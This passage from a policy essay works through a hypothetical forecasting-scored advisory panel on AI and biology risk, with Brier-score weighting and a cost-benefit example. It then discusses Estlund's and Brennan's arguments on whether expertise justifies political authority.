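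Members would also change their behaviour more than under the other designs, because their seats would be at stake. They might lobby for easy questions or keep quiet about an unusual worry. Whoever wrote the questions would gain power over who stayed. A US committee that lost most of its pessimists in one round could also fail the legal requirement for balance.

A milder rule would make renewal depend on answering the questions, whatever the score. Making renewal depend on the score suits AI forecasting systems much better than people, because an agency can test a system on thousands of questions and cancel the contract without ending anyone's career. It might also work for inspectors who estimate the risk at hundreds of similar sites each year, provided that someone else counts the accidents.

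### One panel through a year

The milder designs could work together in, for example, a hypothetical 20-person panel advising a health agency on AI and biology. Fifteen members are specialists the agency chose in the usual way. The other five have strong records from a forecasting contest held the year before.

In January, an office outside the panel writes 48 questions that will have answers by the end of November. The questions are split equally among AI test results, laboratory studies, reported misuse, and laws and company policies. The agency also announces how it will use the answers.

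Members get 16 questions in each of February, May and August. They answer alone, discuss their reasons, and answer again. The agency scores members on their first answers, so nobody can gain by copying, and uses the second answers for advice. At 20 minutes a question, this takes each member 16 hours a year, compared with about 100 days for members of the US reactor committee.

In December, the agency works out each person's average Brier score relative to the rest of the panel. It then checks how much of the difference is skill. Members' scores on the odd-numbered questions have a correlation of 0.2 with their scores on the even-numbered ones, so by the Spearman-Brown formula the reliability of all 48 is

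2 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.33

The agency gives each member a weight of

1 + 0.33 × (standard deviations better than the panel's average)

and sets a minimum of zero.

The agency now has to decide whether to require extra safeguards on AI models. It asks how likely it is that a quarter of the novices with AI would complete the tasks, compared with 5% of those without, if Active Site repeated its trial next year.

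| Members | Average score | Weight each | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best five | 1.3 standard deviations better | 1.43 | 9% |
| Middle ten | Average | 1 | 6% |
| Worst five | 1.3 standard deviations worse | 0.57 | 3% |

The plain average is 6% and the weighted average is 6.6%. The panel also has to judge how much harm such a capability would do. Nobody has a record on that, so the agency weights everyone equally. The members say it would raise the yearly chance of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%, the same as the median in Parry and colleagues' survey, and that the safeguards would remove three quarters of the increase. If an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, the safeguards are worth

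0.06 × 0.004 × 0.75 × $1 trillion = $180 million a year

with equal weights, and about $200 million with performance weights. They cost $100 million, so either figure justifies them. The weights would have changed the answer only if the cost had been between $180 million and $200 million.

Under the rule from January, the head of the agency must either introduce the safeguards or publish her reasons for refusing. She may refuse because she thinks the members have overestimated the harm, or because the safeguards would also block useful medical research. If the two averages had supported different decisions, the rule would have left the choice to her, because one year's record is too little evidence to decide the matter.

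The agency publishes the panel's joint score and tells each member their own. The reliability of the record should rise to about 0.5 after a second year of similar questions and to about 0.6 after a third. The agency starts to publish individual bands only after that third year. It doesn't use the scores to remove anyone.

Most of the benefit in this example comes from asking for probabilities and committing to a rule in advance, and the weights add very little. The panel could also go wrong in ways that wouldn't show up in the scores. All 20 members might greatly underestimate the harm, and the 12 questions on AI test results might all depend on how good one new model turned out to be.

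### Expertise and authority

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that even if an agency found people who reliably judged risks better than everyone else, this would not entitle them to rule. He accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others, but he denies that those people should therefore be in charge. Similarly, a dentist may not operate without her patient's consent, even though she knows what is best for his teeth.

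Estlund thinks that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Rule by the wise fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who is wise. People of all political views can check a forecaster's Brier score, so they may agree on who predicted 48 events best. They could still disagree about who should decide how much danger the public must accept, and they could reasonably object to the choice of those events.

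He adds that a group chosen for its knowledge may share other traits that distort its judgement, and that nobody may be able to identify those traits and correct for them. Forecasting contests already attract a narrow range of people, mostly those with free time and an interest in numbers, and selection can narrow the range further. Suppose a fifth of the applicants share an outlook that happened to suit last year's questions, and so score half a standard deviation better on average than the rest. They will take about 40% of the places if the agency admits the top 5%. If their advantage is a full standard deviation, they will take about 64%.

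Choosing panel members by track record might select people who share an outlook, such as confidence in rapid AI progress, which would have raised people's scores over the past few years. These members would find one another's arguments convincing, and outsiders would mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Selecting by credentials creates a similar problem, since professors are not a cross-section of society either. But the EU and the UN partly offset it with rules on nationality and gender, which a ranking by score would override.

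Value judgements also enter before anyone makes a forecast. The institute's biology study asked about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, so one that killed 90,000 people would not have counted. A panel that forecasts only deaths gives no warning about lost jobs or government surveillance. Someone has to decide how much money a life is worth to the agency, whether future people count as much as present ones, and whether a risk is worse when the people who bear it get none of the benefit. In the imaginary panel, the $1 trillion figure depended on all these judgements, and changing it would have affected the decision far more than the performance weights did.

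#### Brennan's right to competent decisions

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends giving more political power to competent people in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that if jurors convicted a defendant after ignoring or misunderstanding the evidence, it would be wrong to enforce their verdict, however fairly the court had picked them. Brennan thinks the same is true of any political decision that could seriously harm people, and that citizens have a right not to have such decisions imposed on them by a body that is incompetent or acts in bad faith.

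Brennan's argument avoids part of Estlund's objection. He agrees that knowing better doesn't give anyone authority, but argues that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. On this view, a regulator only has to show that some people are too unreliable to make decisions that could kill thousands, not that its best forecaster deserves to rule.

Brennan was writing mainly about voters, but his argument seems stronger for appointed officials, because nobody has a basic right to a seat on a safety committee. The argument supports setting a minimum standard more than it supports ranking candidates. For example, a government could refuse to put someone in charge of risk estimates if their forecasts on several hundred questions had been clearly less accurate than always predicting no change.

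Competence is hard to measure. A jury that ignores the evidence is plainly incompetent, but a low score on 40 questions may be bad luck. Even a reliable score would cover only part of an official's job. A strict version of the standard could also disqualify nearly everyone, since individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat the no-change rule in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

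#### Advice without power

A narrower reply to Estlund is that advisers chosen by track record don't need any authority. A minister can still reject their advice, and voters can still remove the minister. Choosing advisers by accuracy is then as democratic as choosing them by their degrees, and may be more so, because the public can check a score more easily than a professor's reputation.

The reply works well for publishing scores and weighting estimates, but less well when advice is hard to refuse. The head of the imaginary agency had to publish her reasons for departing from the panel's result, which gave the panel some power over her. If an outbreak followed, journalists would ask why she had ignored the best forecasters in the country. A cautious official might always follow the panel's result, and the panel would then be making policy without anyone having decided that it should.

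Reserved seats raise the same concern if the panel has formal powers. On the EU panel, a third of the members can support a colleague's request for the AI Office to demand information from a company. Six forecasters would need 14 others to reach that number, so reserving six seats raises little concern. A government that makes appointments to a decision-making post depend on track record is doing more than taking advice, and it would need Brennan's argument, or a similar one, to justify that.

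Elected officials could keep more control by setting the terms in advance. A legislature could decide which harms the panel must forecast, how much weight each harm gets, and what level of risk requires the agency to respond. It could also let affected groups propose questions. The advisers would then estimate probabilities within limits that voters can change. However, most legislatures have avoided stating publicly how many deaths they would accept.
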